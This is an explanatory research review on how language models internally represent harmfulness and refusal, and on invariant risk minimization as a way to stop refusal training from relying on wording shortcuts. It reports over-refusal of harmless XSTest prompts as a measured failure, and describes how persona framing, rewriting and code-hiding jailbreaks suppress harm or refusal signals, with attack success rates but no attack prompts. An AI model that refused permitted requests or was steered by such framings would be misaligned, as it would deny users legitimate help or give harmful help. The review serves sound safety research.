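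Reblitz-Richardson then swapped parts of the hidden states between 42 pairs of matched requests. Swapping more of the moral content changed the model's moral judgments more, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about what a single harm direction could produce. In a similar test on Llama 3.1 8B, refusal depended on moral content more broadly, so the narrow link between refusal and harm in OLMo-3 is not universal.

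### How much the harm signal depends on wording

A harm direction can still partly reflect a request's wording, as in the toy calculation. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's hidden states. The probes were at least 98% accurate on data like their training data. But one probe for Llama 3.1 70B, trained on one collection of harmful questions and Alpaca's harmless instructions, classified only 0.5% of HarmBench's requests and 0.4% of AdvBench's as harmful.

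They also had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests while preserving the grammar, so that a question about making a weapon might become one about baking. The probes correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of these harmless versions. Accuracy rose to between 83% and 100% when GPT-4o paraphrased a sample of them, which shows that the probes had learned the phrasing of the harmful datasets.

Wang, Wei and colleagues suggest that the models' representations may lack a stable notion of harm, but their results do not establish that, because a probe trained on confounded data can use phrasing even if the hidden states also encode harm. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports a better-controlled test on XSTest prompts with matched wording. A probe restricted to surface features was close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.54 (the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt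 above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing). A probe of the hidden states of Falcon-Mamba 7B could still separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. The model therefore represented something beyond surface wording, but the test used only short English questions, so it does not show whether that signal persists in role-play or translation.

### HARC

If a model represents a request as harmful but does not refuse it, training can try to strengthen the link between the harmfulness signal and the refusal signal. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) first measured both signals for three families of jailbreak, and also measured them while the model was writing its answer.

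| Type of jailbreak | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Harm signal during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewriting the request | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Hiding the request in code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Weaker |

Persona framing fits the account in which a model recognizes a harmful request but does not refuse it. Rewriting is harder to explain, because the model answered even though the refusal signal was present. A single signal in the prompt evidently does not determine whether the model refuses.

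HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) trains a model to activate both signals on harmful requests. Let *p*ₕ be the cosine between the hidden state at the end of the instruction and the harm direction, and *p*ᵣ the cosine between the hidden state just before the answer and the refusal direction. For a harmful request, the penalty is

max(0, *m* − *p*ₕ) + max(0, *m* − *p*ᵣ),

where *m* is the level that each signal should reach. With *m* = 0.5, a persona prompt that gives *p*ₕ = 0.6 and *p*ᵣ = 0.1 has a penalty of 0 + 0.4, so training pushes up only the refusal signal. For a harmless request, the penalty is max(0, *p*ₕ) + max(0, *p*ᵣ), which pushes both signals down to zero. Chua and colleagues apply the same penalties to the first 32 tokens of the answer. They also train on written refusals and penalise changes to the model's answers to harmless requests.

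HARC cut the average attack success rate across four kinds of jailbreak from 43.0% to 9.2% on Llama 3.1 8B, and refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 10.9% to 3.5%. On Qwen2.5 7B, attack success fell from 63.2% to 13.3% and XSTest refusals from 9.1% to 2.6%. Ordinary supervised training on the same data lowered Llama's attack success to 15.7% but raised its XSTest refusals to 23.9%. This comparison does not show that coupling the signals caused HARC's better results, because supervised training also lacked the penalty that preserved answers to harmless requests, which could account for some of the difference in over-refusal.

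The gains were small where there was little harm signal to strengthen. For requests hidden in code, attack success on Llama fell only from 35% to 29%. Chua and colleagues did not test attacks designed with knowledge of HARC, so the averages may not hold against an attacker who tries to suppress both signals.

### How the training method changes refusal

Different training methods can also produce different internal mechanisms for refusal. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models in three ways: supervised training, a form of preference training called ORPO, and reasoning-augmented training, which adds written reasoning before the safety decision. The table shows how often each model answered harmful requests from two jailbreak collections and refused harmless ones from XSTest.

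| Model | Training | WildJailbreak answered | StrongREJECT answered | XSTest refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Supervised | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | Reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | Preference | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Supervised | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| | Reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | Preference | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | Supervised | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
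| | Reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | Preference | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Adding reasoning reduced over-refusal in all three models but had little effect on WildJailbreak. Preference training gave the best resistance to both collections but led to refusals of about a third of the harmless prompts. It used a different set of 11,179 prompts, while the other methods shared 20,000, so part of its advantage could come from the data.

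Supervised and preference training produced internal refusal directions that were more similar to each other than to the one from reasoning-augmented training. In Llama and Qwen, the refusal signal grew gradually across the layers after reasoning-augmented training but peaked in the middle layers after the other methods. The components responsible for refusal also changed. In Llama, the component with the largest effect after supervised training was an attention head, which moves information between tokens. After reasoning-augmented training, it was a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately.

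Nguyen and colleagues link these patterns to weaknesses. For example, the supervised Llama and Gemma models were especially vulnerable to role play and similar framings. They attribute this to the models' reliance on attention heads that respond to particular words. The evidence is suggestive, but they did not change those heads and measure whether the vulnerability changed. Their refusal direction also comes from comparing harmful with harmless prompts, so, unlike the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, it does not separate recognizing harm from deciding to refuse.

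### Failures of recognition and failures of decision

Persona framing is the clearest failure of decision, because the refusal signal falls while the harm signal remains. Hiding a request in code looks more like a failure of recognition. Rewriting a request falls between the two, since the harm signal is missing from the prompt but appears once the model starts to answer. Zhao and colleagues found models refusing requests that they represented as harmless, so over-refusal can also be a failure of decision. Refusal triggers may work this way too, by leading directly to refusal, or they may raise the harm signal.

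Refusal rates cannot show whether a model lacks a harm signal or has one that doesn't lead it to refuse. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of encoded prompts, points out that a missing signal calls for more or better safety data, whereas an unused one calls for repairing its link to refusal. The study tried to tell the two apart with a probe but withdrew the attempt.

The same uncertainty applies to the past-tense requests and paraphrases that GPT-4o failed to refuse, since those experiments recorded only its answers. Even a measured drop in the harm signal would be ambiguous for the past-tense requests, because putting a request in the past tense can make it actually less harmful.

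## How does invariant risk minimization work, and how would it apply to refusal?

Models learn to refuse harmless phrases when those phrases predict refusal in the pooled training data. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses differences between environments to train the model not to rely on shortcuts like this. In the cows-and-camels example, the model should learn to use the animal's shape and ignore the grass, because the link between grass and cows varies between countries. Nobody has to identify the grass as a shortcut beforehand.

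### A cause, an effect and two environments

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the idea with three variables:

- *X*₁ is random noise with variance σ².
- *Y* is *X*₁ plus more noise with variance σ².
- *X*₂ is *Y* plus noise with variance 1.

The task is to predict *Y* from its cause, *X*₁, and its effect, *X*₂. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20.

A least-squares prediction from *X*₁ alone has a coefficient of 1 in both environments. The best coefficient for *X*₂ alone is σ²/(σ² + ½), which is 0.952 in one environment and 0.976 in the other. It changes because *X*₂ is *Y* plus a fixed amount of noise, which matters less when *Y* varies more.

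The change is small, and ordinary training can reach a much lower average error by ignoring it. With equal amounts of data from both environments, the best pooled predictor gives *X*₁ a weight of about 0.06 and *X*₂ a weight of about 0.94. Its average squared error is 0.94, compared with 15 for a predictor that uses only *X*₁. But in a new environment where something sets *X*₂ to a million whatever the value of *Y*, the pooled predictor is off by more than 900,000, while the predictor that uses only *X*₁, the cause of *Y*, is as accurate as before.

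In causal terms, Arjovsky and colleagues treat each environment as the result of an intervention, a change to the process that generates the data. An intervention may change how *X*₁ and *X*₂ arise, or how noisy *Y* is, but not the average value of *Y* for given values of its causes. Under these conditions, the predictor with the lowest worst-case error uses only the direct causes of *Y*. Rewording a request resembles such an intervention because it changes the request's form but not the developer's rule for judging its intent.

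### From the principle to a penalty

IRM divides a predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier *w*, which turns the features into a prediction. If *R*ᵉ is the error in environment *e*, the IRM problem is to

minimise Σₑ *R*ᵉ(*w* ∘ Φ) over Φ and *w*,

subject to *w* being the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every training environment.

In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026), one of IRM's inventors, restates the constraint in terms of probability. With the usual classification loss and no limit on the kind of classifier, the constraint means that *Y* is independent of the environment given Φ(*X*). Someone who knows the features learns nothing more about the right answer by learning which environment an example came from. Empty features satisfy this too, so the first line of the problem is needed to make the features useful.

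The problem has two levels because the constraint contains its own minimisation. To check a candidate Φ, a developer has to find the best classifier for each environment, and any change to Φ can change all of them. Repeating this at every training step would be impractical for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues derive an approximation, IRMv1, in five steps.

1. They replace the constraint with a penalty. The objective becomes the sum of *R*ᵉ(*w* ∘ Φ) + λ*D*(*w*, Φ, *e*) over the environments, where *D* measures how far *w* is from optimal in environment *e* and λ sets the weight of the penalty.
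2. They choose a *D* that changes smoothly. The obvious choice is the squared distance between *w* and the best classifier for the environment, but it fails on the regression example. Let the features be *X*₁ and *cX*₂, so that *c* = 0 removes the effect, and let *w* use only the first feature. With σ² = 10, the best classifier puts a weight of 0.909/*c* on the second feature. As *c* approaches 0, which is the right answer, the distance grows without limit. Measuring how badly *w* violates the equations for the least-squares solution avoids this. That penalty is 100*c*² in one environment and 400*c*² in the other, so it falls smoothly to zero.
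3. They fix *w*. Otherwise, training could shrink Φ and enlarge *w* by the same factor, which would reduce the penalty without changing any prediction.
4. They set *w* to the number 1. For linear predictors, they prove that a single fixed number can represent every solution that a longer *w* could. Φ now produces the model's final score, and *w* is a dummy multiplier.
5. They extend the penalty to other losses. For squared error, the violation in step 2 is, apart from a constant factor, the derivative of the error with respect to *w*. Other losses have such a derivative too.

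IRMv1 therefore minimises

Σₑ [*R*ᵉ(Φ) + λ(d*R*ᵉ(*w*Φ)/d*w* at *w* = 1)²].

The derivative shows whether multiplying all the model's scores by slightly more or less than 1 would reduce the error in that environment. If larger scores would help in one environment and smaller scores in another, no single scale is best in both, and the penalty is positive. Setting λ to 0 gives ERM. In practice, the derivative is estimated from small batches of examples, and squaring a noisy estimate from one batch would overestimate the penalty on average. Training therefore multiplies the estimates from two separate batches.

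IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling the scores would help, a weaker test than the original constraint. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that this gap can matter even in very small problems. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) proves that IRM itself can rely on shortcuts when there are too few environments.

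### Coloured digits and marked texts

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, a modified collection of handwritten digits. The model had to classify each digit as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), but the researchers reversed a random 25% of the labels, so a digit's shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green. Colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test environment.

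| Method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without colour | 75% | 75% |

The ERM model did far worse than chance on the test images because it had learned to classify mainly by colour. IRMv1's accuracy was about 17 points lower than ERM's in training but about 50 points higher in the test environment. It still did worse than a model trained without colour, so it still relied partly on colour.

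The method can also work on text. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, built shortcuts into three collections of texts in three ways. They varied the strength of the shortcuts between two training environments and reversed them in the test. In one case, the model had to predict whether readers had found Amazon book reviews helpful, and the shortcut was a set of marker words inserted into the reviews. The markers agreed with the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. Test accuracy was 11.7% with ERM and 67.2% with IRMv1. IRMv1 did better in all nine combinations of text and shortcut, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, but lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on texts like those in training.

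Invariant risk minimization also helped with a naturally occurring correlation, between gender and profession. Grunenwald and colleagues trained a model to tell two professions apart from short biographies, where it could use the person's gender as a shortcut. They sampled the biographies so that gender matched the stereotype for the profession in 99% of one training environment and 80% of the other, then reversed the pattern in the test. Invariant risk minimization raised average accuracy over ten pairs of professions from 43.35% to 78.78%.

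The results were more mixed when the shortcut carried some meaning. Grunenwald and colleagues added the names of well-known actors to film reviews, so that one name usually went with praise and another with criticism. ERM was 87.0% accurate when the name agreed with the review and 57.4% when it did not. A strong IRMv1 penalty narrowed this gap from 29.6 points to 5.5, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 75.9% to 71.6%. The form of a request can likewise carry information that a model needs, such as which language to reply in.

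These conditions favour IRM because the researchers knew the shortcut, arranged the environments to expose it, and trained only one final layer on top of a fixed language model. Lopez-Paz concedes that there has been limited evidence that IRM works better than ERM.

### A worked example with a wrapper

The same calculation can be done for refusal with two cues. Suppose a developer has equal numbers of English and French requests, and the model should refuse half of those in each language. One cue is an internal signal of intent, which gives the correct decision for 75% of requests in both languages. The other is whether the request comes inside a role-play scene. In this dataset, most role-play requests happen to be harmful and most plain ones harmless, so a model that refuses every role-play request and answers everything else is right about 90% of the English requests and 80% of the French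 ones.

If a cue is right with probability *p*, a classifier minimises the usual logistic loss by giving it a score of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the log-odds that the cue is right.

| | Intent cue | Wrapper cue |
|---|---|---|
| Right in English | 75% | 90% |
| Right in French | 75% | 80% |
| Error on the pooled data | 25% | 15% |
| Best log-odds in English | 1.10 | 2.20 |
| Best log-odds in French | 1.10 | 1.39 |
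| Best log-odds on the pooled data | 1.10 | 1.73 |
| IRMv1 penalty in each language | 0 | 0.0075 |
| Error if the wrapper is right only 10% of the time | 25% | 90% |

Empirical risk minimization (ERM) produces a model that relies on the wrapper because doing so gives a lower error on the pooled data. The problem is that the best log-odds score for the wrapper differs from language to language, while the best score for the intent cue stays the same.

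For a cue with score *s*, the derivative in the IRMv1 penalty is *s* × (*q* − *p*), where *q* is the probability corresponding to the score and *p* is how often the cue is actually right. The wrapper's pooled score of 1.73 corresponds to a probability of 85%. In English, where the wrapper is right 90% of the time, the derivative is 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.90) = −0.087, so a larger score would reduce the loss. In French, the derivative is +0.087, so a smaller score would reduce it. The penalty is the square of the derivative, about 0.0075 in each language. For the intent cue, *q* and *p* are both 75%, so the penalty is zero.

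A penalty of 0.0075 is tiny compared with the losses. The average logistic loss is 0.42 for a model that relies on the wrapper and 0.56 for one that relies on intent, so the wrapper model has the lower total of loss plus penalty until λ reaches about 19. How well IRMv1 works can therefore depend heavily on λ, which the developer has to choose without seeing the environments that matter.

The last row of the table covers a new language in which users mostly ask for role-play for innocent reasons and make harmful requests directly, so the wrapper rule is wrong 90% of the time.

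ERM would still fail if the model combined the two cues. Kamath and colleagues analysed an abstract version of Colored MNIST with the same percentages, using squared error instead of logistic loss. The ERM predictor followed the shortcut whenever the two cues disagreed. When the shortcut's accuracy fell to 10%, that predictor's loss was 0.985, worse than the 0.5 for one that always output zero. The IRM predictor used only the stable cue, and its loss stayed at 0.375.

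### V-REx and group DRO

Two related methods work with the errors in each environment and do not check whether a classifier is optimal. V-REx comes from Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. It minimises

Σₑ *R*ᵉ + β × (variance of *R*ᵉ across the environments),

where β sets the weight of the penalty and β = 0 gives ERM. In the refusal example, the wrapper's pooled score has a logistic loss of 0.34 in English and 0.51 in French, while the intent cue's loss is 0.56 in both. V-REx therefore penalises only the wrapper, as IRMv1 does.

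IRM and V-REx treat the regression example differently. A prediction from the cause has the same coefficient in both environments, so IRM accepts it. But its squared errors are 10 and 20, with a variance of 25, because *Y* is noisier in one environment. The pooled predictor, which relies mostly on the effect, has errors of 0.92 and 0.96, with a variance of about 0.0004. V-REx penalises this variance, so it would penalise the correct predictor far more than the pooled one. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. It could matter for refusal because some forms of a request are harder to judge than others, and a model can equalise its errors by getting worse on the easy forms. Wang and colleagues found this when they added V-REx to safety training.

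V-REx has an advantage over IRM when environments differ in the mix of inputs they contain. It did better on versions of Colored MNIST where some digits, classes or shades were more common in one environment than in the other. On the original version the two were close, with test accuracies of 68.7% for V-REx and 66.9% for IRM. Krueger and colleagues note that some results in this comparison came from settings tuned on the test set. Refusal training could not be tuned this way for a form of request that had not yet appeared.

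Group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, minimises the error of the group on which the model does worst:

minimise max *R*ᵍ over all groups *g*.

Group DRO minimises the worst group's error and needs no agreement between groups. Arjovsky and colleagues show that this amounts to minimising some weighted average of the groups' errors, so in the regression example it would still rely heavily on the effect. In the refusal example, with the two languages as groups, it would favour the wrapper over intent, because the wrapper's worst error is 20% and intent's is 25%. On Colored MNIST, group DRO with environments as groups reached only 22.3% accuracy in the test.

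Group DRO gives a different result with better groups. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, form one group for each combination of label and suspected shortcut. For refusal, the groups would be harmful and wrapped, harmful and plain, harmless and wrapped, and harmless and plain. The wrapper rule gets every request wrong in two of these groups, so its worst-group error is 100%. If the intent cue is equally reliable in all four, its worst-group error is 25%, and group DRO selects it. However, the developer has to know which shortcut to look for and label the training data for it, whereas with IRM the developer only has to know which environment each example came from.

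Sagawa and colleagues also found that group DRO did little for models that fitted their training data almost perfectly, because they had almost no training error left to reduce in any group. In one test, the model judged whether one sentence contradicted another, and could use words such as "never" as a shortcut for detecting contradiction. After standard training, accuracy on the worst group was 65.7% with ERM and 66.4% with group DRO. When the researchers stopped training early, it was 66.0% with ERM and 77.7% with group DRO.

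### What the refusal data would need

The parts of IRM correspond to parts of the refusal problem as follows.

| Part of IRM | Cows and camels | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A picture | A prompt, *g*(*z*, *c*) |
| Label | The animal's name | The correct decision, *y*(*z*) |
| Environment | A country | A form, *c* |
| Representation Φ | Features of the picture | The model's hidden state |
| Classifier *w* | The step from features to a name | The step from hidden state to refusing or answering |
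| What should stay constant | The link between shape and name | The link between intent and decision |
| What should vary | The link between grass and name | The link between wording and decision |

The classifier is the least obvious part to identify, because a language model produces words rather than a single decision. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), which applies IRM to reasoning, treats the body of the language model as Φ and its last layer, which turns hidden states into probabilities for the next word, as *w*. The constraint then covers every word of the answer. For refusal, it would be simpler to apply IRMv1 to one score, such as the log-odds that the model refuses. Reinforcement learning adds a complication, because it provides rewards for answers rather than correct labels. V-REx needs an error for each form, which Wang and colleagues define as the negative of the average reward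 across intents.

IRM can discard a shortcut only if the shortcut's link to the correct decision differs between environments. Grunenwald and colleagues varied the size of this difference and found that IRMv1 began to discard the shortcut even when the difference was small, and did better as it grew. With no difference, the two environments were statistically identical and IRMv1 had no more information than ERM. Splitting one refusal dataset at random would therefore not help. If the word "fake" predicts refusal equally well in instructions, questions and French, IRM's penalty won't discourage the model from using it.

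IRM needs the link between intent and decision to stay the same across environments. If labelers judge French requests more harshly than English ones, or if the developer's policy allows more in fiction, that link varies too, and IRM may discard the intent along with the shortcuts. Lopez-Paz describes the lack of a general recipe for choosing environments as a central obstacle to this kind of generalization.

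Every environment also needs harmless requests. If a developer trains only on harmful requests from AdvBench, rewritten in 20 forms, constant refusal is optimal in every form and satisfies the IRM constraint exactly. The IRMv1 and V-REx penalties both go to zero as the model becomes certain of refusing, so neither penalty trains it to use the intent, however many forms the developer adds.

Including some harmless requests in each form is not enough if their share differs between forms. Suppose 80% of the requests in play scenes are harmful but only 20% of the plain instructions are, and each form is its own environment. A model could judge requests by form alone, giving every play scene log-odds of 1.39 in favour of refusal and every instruction log-odds of 1.39 in favour of answering. It would be wrong 20% of the time in each environment, which is better than the 25% error of the intent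 cue. The IRMv1 penalty would be zero, because each score is the best constant score for its own environment and the model never has to use the same score in both. The V-REx penalty would also be zero, because the losses are equal. Group DRO over the two forms would select this model as well, since its worst error is 20%. To rule it out, the developer would need the same proportion of harmful requests in every form, so that form alone does not predict whether to refuse.

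## Why does invariant risk minimization often do no better than ordinary training?

The worked examples so far had one shortcut, two environments and a model too simple to memorise anything. Real models can combine many shortcuts and memorise much of their training data, and both abilities make it easier for a model to satisfy IRM's constraint while still relying on a shortcut.

### Combining shortcuts

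Rosenfeld and colleagues proved their results for a simple model of how data arise. The label *y* is +1 or −1, and every input is built from two kinds of feature:

- Invariant features follow a normal distribution with mean *y*μ and a fixed variance, which are the same in every environment.
- Environmental features also follow a normal distribution, but its mean *y*μₑ and variance σₑ² depend on the environment *e*.

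For refusal, *y* would be the correct decision, the invariant features would describe a request's intent, and the environmental features would describe its form. The analysis assumes unlimited data from each environment, so any failure comes from IRM's objective rather than from too few examples.

In a linear setting with *E* training environments and *d* environmental features, IRM finds the predictor that uses only the invariant features if *E* is greater than *d*, except in rare coincidences. If *E* is *d* or less, some predictor that also uses environmental features satisfies IRM's constraint. IRM selects that predictor because it has a lower training error than the invariant one.

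The proof combines unstable shortcuts into a stable one. Suppose the environments are two languages, and two features of a request's form each have variance 1. For requests that the model should refuse, the features' means are 0.8 and 0.4 in English, and 0.4 and 0.8 in French. For requests it should answer, the means have the opposite signs. The best weight for a single feature is twice its mean divided by its variance. For the first feature, that is 1.6 in English and 0.8 in French, so IRM rejects it, and it rejects the second feature for the same reason. But the sum of the two has a mean of 1.2 and a variance of 2 in both languages, so its best weight is 1.2 in both and IRM accepts it.

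This sum gives the correct decision for 80% of requests. If an intent feature is correct for 75%, a model that uses both is correct for 86% in training. In a new language where both form features are correlated with the opposite decision, the model's accuracy falls to 40%.

Finding such a combination means solving one equation per environment for *d* unknown weights, which is generally possible unless there are more equations than unknowns. A third environment with means of 0.2 and 0.4 would rule out the sum, because the sum's best weight there would be 0.6. No other combination of the two features would work in all three environments.

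Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that a predictor using only environmental features can satisfy the constraint and make fewer training errors than the invariant one. The sum does this in the example, with 80% accuracy against the invariant predictor's 75%. They expect such predictors to be more common when there are far fewer environments than environmental features.

A simulation with six environmental features matched the theory. When the test data resembled the training data, the invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy and the environmental features allowed 99.8%. With up to six environments, IRM generally did about as well as ERM, and both failed badly when the researchers reversed the relationship between the environmental features and the labels. With more than six, IRM came close to the invariant predictor, but training was still unstable and often ended at the ERM solution unless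 the researchers carefully tuned the penalty weight and learning rate.

### Forms unlike those in training

A non-linear model can behave differently on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Rosenfeld and colleagues use this to construct a predictor that looks invariant in training. They draw a ball around the centre of each training environment's data, large enough to hold nearly all of it. The predictor uses only invariant features inside the balls, but outside them it uses all features, as ERM would.

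Only the few training examples outside the balls contribute to the penalty. With 100 environmental features, a suitable radius leaves fewer than four examples in a million outside, and the penalty shrinks roughly with the square of that fraction. The predictor therefore scores almost perfectly on IRM's objective. But in a sufficiently distant environment, almost all the data fall outside the balls, where the predictor matches ERM's. If that environment also reverses the shortcuts strongly enough, the predictor can be wrong about 97.5% of the time.

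The equivalent for refusal would be a model that judges requests by intent when their form is close to its training data and by wording otherwise, which is what refusal training aims to prevent. However, the theorem shows only that such a predictor exists, not that training would find it. In *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2022) point out that the predictor's output jumps at the edge of each ball, and that it is hard to verify whether real neural networks behave this way.

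### A shortcut that IRMv1 accepts

IRMv1 can also fail in a setting where full IRM succeeds. Kamath and colleagues show this in an example with two cues, like their version of Colored MNIST but with different error rates. The stable cue is wrong 10% of the time in every environment. The shortcut is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% in the test. The table shows predictions, which range from −1 to 1, for cases where the stable cue points to +1.

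| | ERM | Full IRM | IRMv1 constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction when the cues agree | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Prediction when they disagree | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| Loss in the first training environment | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Loss in the second training environment | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Loss in the test environment | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The last column shows the predictor obtained by enforcing IRMv1's condition exactly, as a very large λ effectively does. This predictor relies on the shortcut even more than ERM's does and has a higher test loss.

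IRMv1 doesn't penalize this predictor because it checks only whether rescaling all the predictions would help. When the cues agree, the best prediction is 0.95 in one training environment and 0.93 in the other, so the predictor's 0.96 is too high. When they disagree, the best predictions are 0.38 and 0.50, so its 0.29 is too low. Scaling every prediction up would increase the first error and reduce the second by the same amount, so the derivative is zero and so is the penalty. Full IRM considers each prediction separately, and it rejects this predictor because the best prediction when the cues disagree changes from 0.38 to 0.50 between environments.

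Adding environments does not necessarily help. For any fixed set of predictions, the derivative that IRMv1 requires to be zero is a straight-line function of the shortcut's error rate, so if it is zero at two different rates, it is zero at all of them. Kamath and colleagues found that IRMv1's condition gives the same predictor no matter how many environments with a shortcut error rate below 28% they add.

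All three predictors follow the stable cue when the cues disagree, so they would make the same yes-or-no decisions and differ only in confidence. In a refusal model, this fault might not show up in refusal rates until something else, such as a second shortcut, reversed a low-confidence decision. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on Colored MNIST with these percentages, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss, whereas IRMv1 had been clearly better on the original version.

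Sampling error can also make the exact constraint fail. In another example, with three environments, the constraint selected the stable cue. Kamath and colleagues then shifted the cues' error rates by at most half a percentage point, as random sampling might. After the shift, no useful predictor satisfied the constraint exactly, and the constraint selected one that always outputs zero. A developer therefore cannot make IRMv1 more reliable by increasing λ alone.

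### How the penalty fades

Large models can fit nearly all their training examples, which makes the IRMv1 penalty disappear. The penalty measures whether rescaling the model's scores would reduce its loss. If the model gives every training example the right answer with near certainty, there is almost no loss left to reduce.

With logistic loss, an example that the model classifies correctly with a score of *m* contributes −*m*/(1 + e*ᵐ*) to the derivative. This is −0.24 for a score of 2 but only −0.00045 for a score of 10. If every example has a score of 10, the penalty is about 0.0000002. The wrapper rule in the previous section had a penalty of 0.0075, more than 30,000 times as large.

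A large model could keep that rule and memorise the exceptions to it. It would then fit all the training data in both languages, and the penalty would be zero, but it would still use the wrapper to judge new requests. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that any model with zero training loss in every environment is a solution to IRM, whatever features it uses. The same holds for IRMv1, and they prove similar failures for V-REx.

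The penalty can be small even when the model doesn't fit the training data perfectly. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, show that the penalty in each environment is at most 2*L*δ, where δ is the total training loss and *L* limits how fast the derivative can change as the scores are rescaled. For a given *L*, a low training loss therefore guarantees a low penalty, even for a predictor that uses shortcuts.

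Lin and colleagues observed this when they trained a network on Colored MNIST with ERM and measured the IRM penalty without applying it. The penalty rose as the network learned to use colour, then fell to nearly zero as it memorised the training images. At that point, changing the colour would still have changed the network's prediction for 60–70% of test images.

They also trained networks with the penalty applied, using different numbers of training images. The table shows test accuracy. Bayesian IRM is their own method, and the last row is for a network trained on images without the colour shortcut.

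| Training images | 50,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.80% | 13.58% | 18.20% | 21.04% |
| IRMv1 | 67.45% | 58.67% | 35.60% | 26.19% |
| V-REx | 69.12% | 63.35% | 43.17% | 32.55% |
| Bayesian IRM | 69.97% | 67.02% | 66.40% | 60.01% |
| ERM without the shortcut | 72.45% | 69.45% | 66.99% | 64.15% |

With 5,000 images, IRMv1 had lost almost all of its advantage over ERM. Larger networks performed worse. With 10,000 images, V-REx's accuracy fell from 55.2% to 32.4% as hidden-layer width increased from 64 to 1,024. Stopping training early and penalising large weights helped, but IRMv1's best accuracy with these methods was 50.69%, compared with 66.40% for Bayesian IRM.

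This problem is probably more serious for refusal than for Colored MNIST. A quarter of the labels in Colored MNIST are wrong at random, so a network can reach a very low training loss only by memorising individual images, and the penalty remains informative until it does. Refusal labels are much less noisy because most follow directly from a written policy. A language model could fit them using some mixture of intent, topic and wording, with little memorisation, so the penalty could fade early in training. Lin and colleagues did not test language models, but a model with billions of parameters trained on a few thousand refusal examples is closer to the right-hand side of their table.

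### DomainBed

The theory doesn't show how often these failures happen with real data. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), who had both helped develop IRM, compared it with ERM and 12 other methods. Their test suite, DomainBed, has seven image datasets, each divided into environments, which they call domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They held out each domain in turn for testing, trained on the rest, and tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method. They ran the whole study three times, training 58,000 models in total.

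Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three ways of using validation data to choose among the 20 combinations. They set aside some examples from the training domains, held out each training domain in turn, or used examples from the test domain. They call the last option an oracle and do not consider it a valid way to compare methods, because a developer would not have data from an unseen domain. The table shows average test accuracy and, separately, accuracy on Colored MNIST. The CORAL method matches the means and covariances of features across domains.

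| Validation data | ERM | IRM | V-REx | CORAL | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 66.6% | 65.4% | 65.6% | 67.5% | 51.5% | 52.0% |
| Held-out training domains | 63.2% | 62.0% | 60.6% | 65.0% | 36.7% | 40.3% |
| Test domain | 68.7% | 66.9% | 68.2% | 69.2% | 57.8% | 67.7% |

IRM's average was lower than ERM's with all three kinds of validation data. Its advantage on Colored MNIST was about ten points when the researchers chose settings using the test domain, but half a point when they used the training domains. Validation examples from the training domains contain the same shortcut as the training examples, so they favour settings that let the model use it. Holding out whole domains should work better in principle, but when the researchers did this, IRM's lead was 3.6 points, which was smaller than the standard error of its score.

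V-REx's ranking also depended on the validation data. It was half a point behind ERM when validated on the test domain, but had the lowest average of all 14 methods when validated on held-out training domains.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beat ERM by more than one point. CORAL is an exception in their own results, at 1.8 points ahead with held-out training domains, but they found no statistically significant improvement over ERM. CORAL's result is a little awkward for IRM's supporters because CORAL matches the distributions of features, which Arjovsky and colleagues had warned can enforce the wrong kind of invariance.

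Using a larger pretrained network raised ERM's accuracy by 3.7 points, more than any of the other methods did. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggest that several methods matched ERM partly because some of their settings, such as a penalty weight near zero, turn them into ERM.

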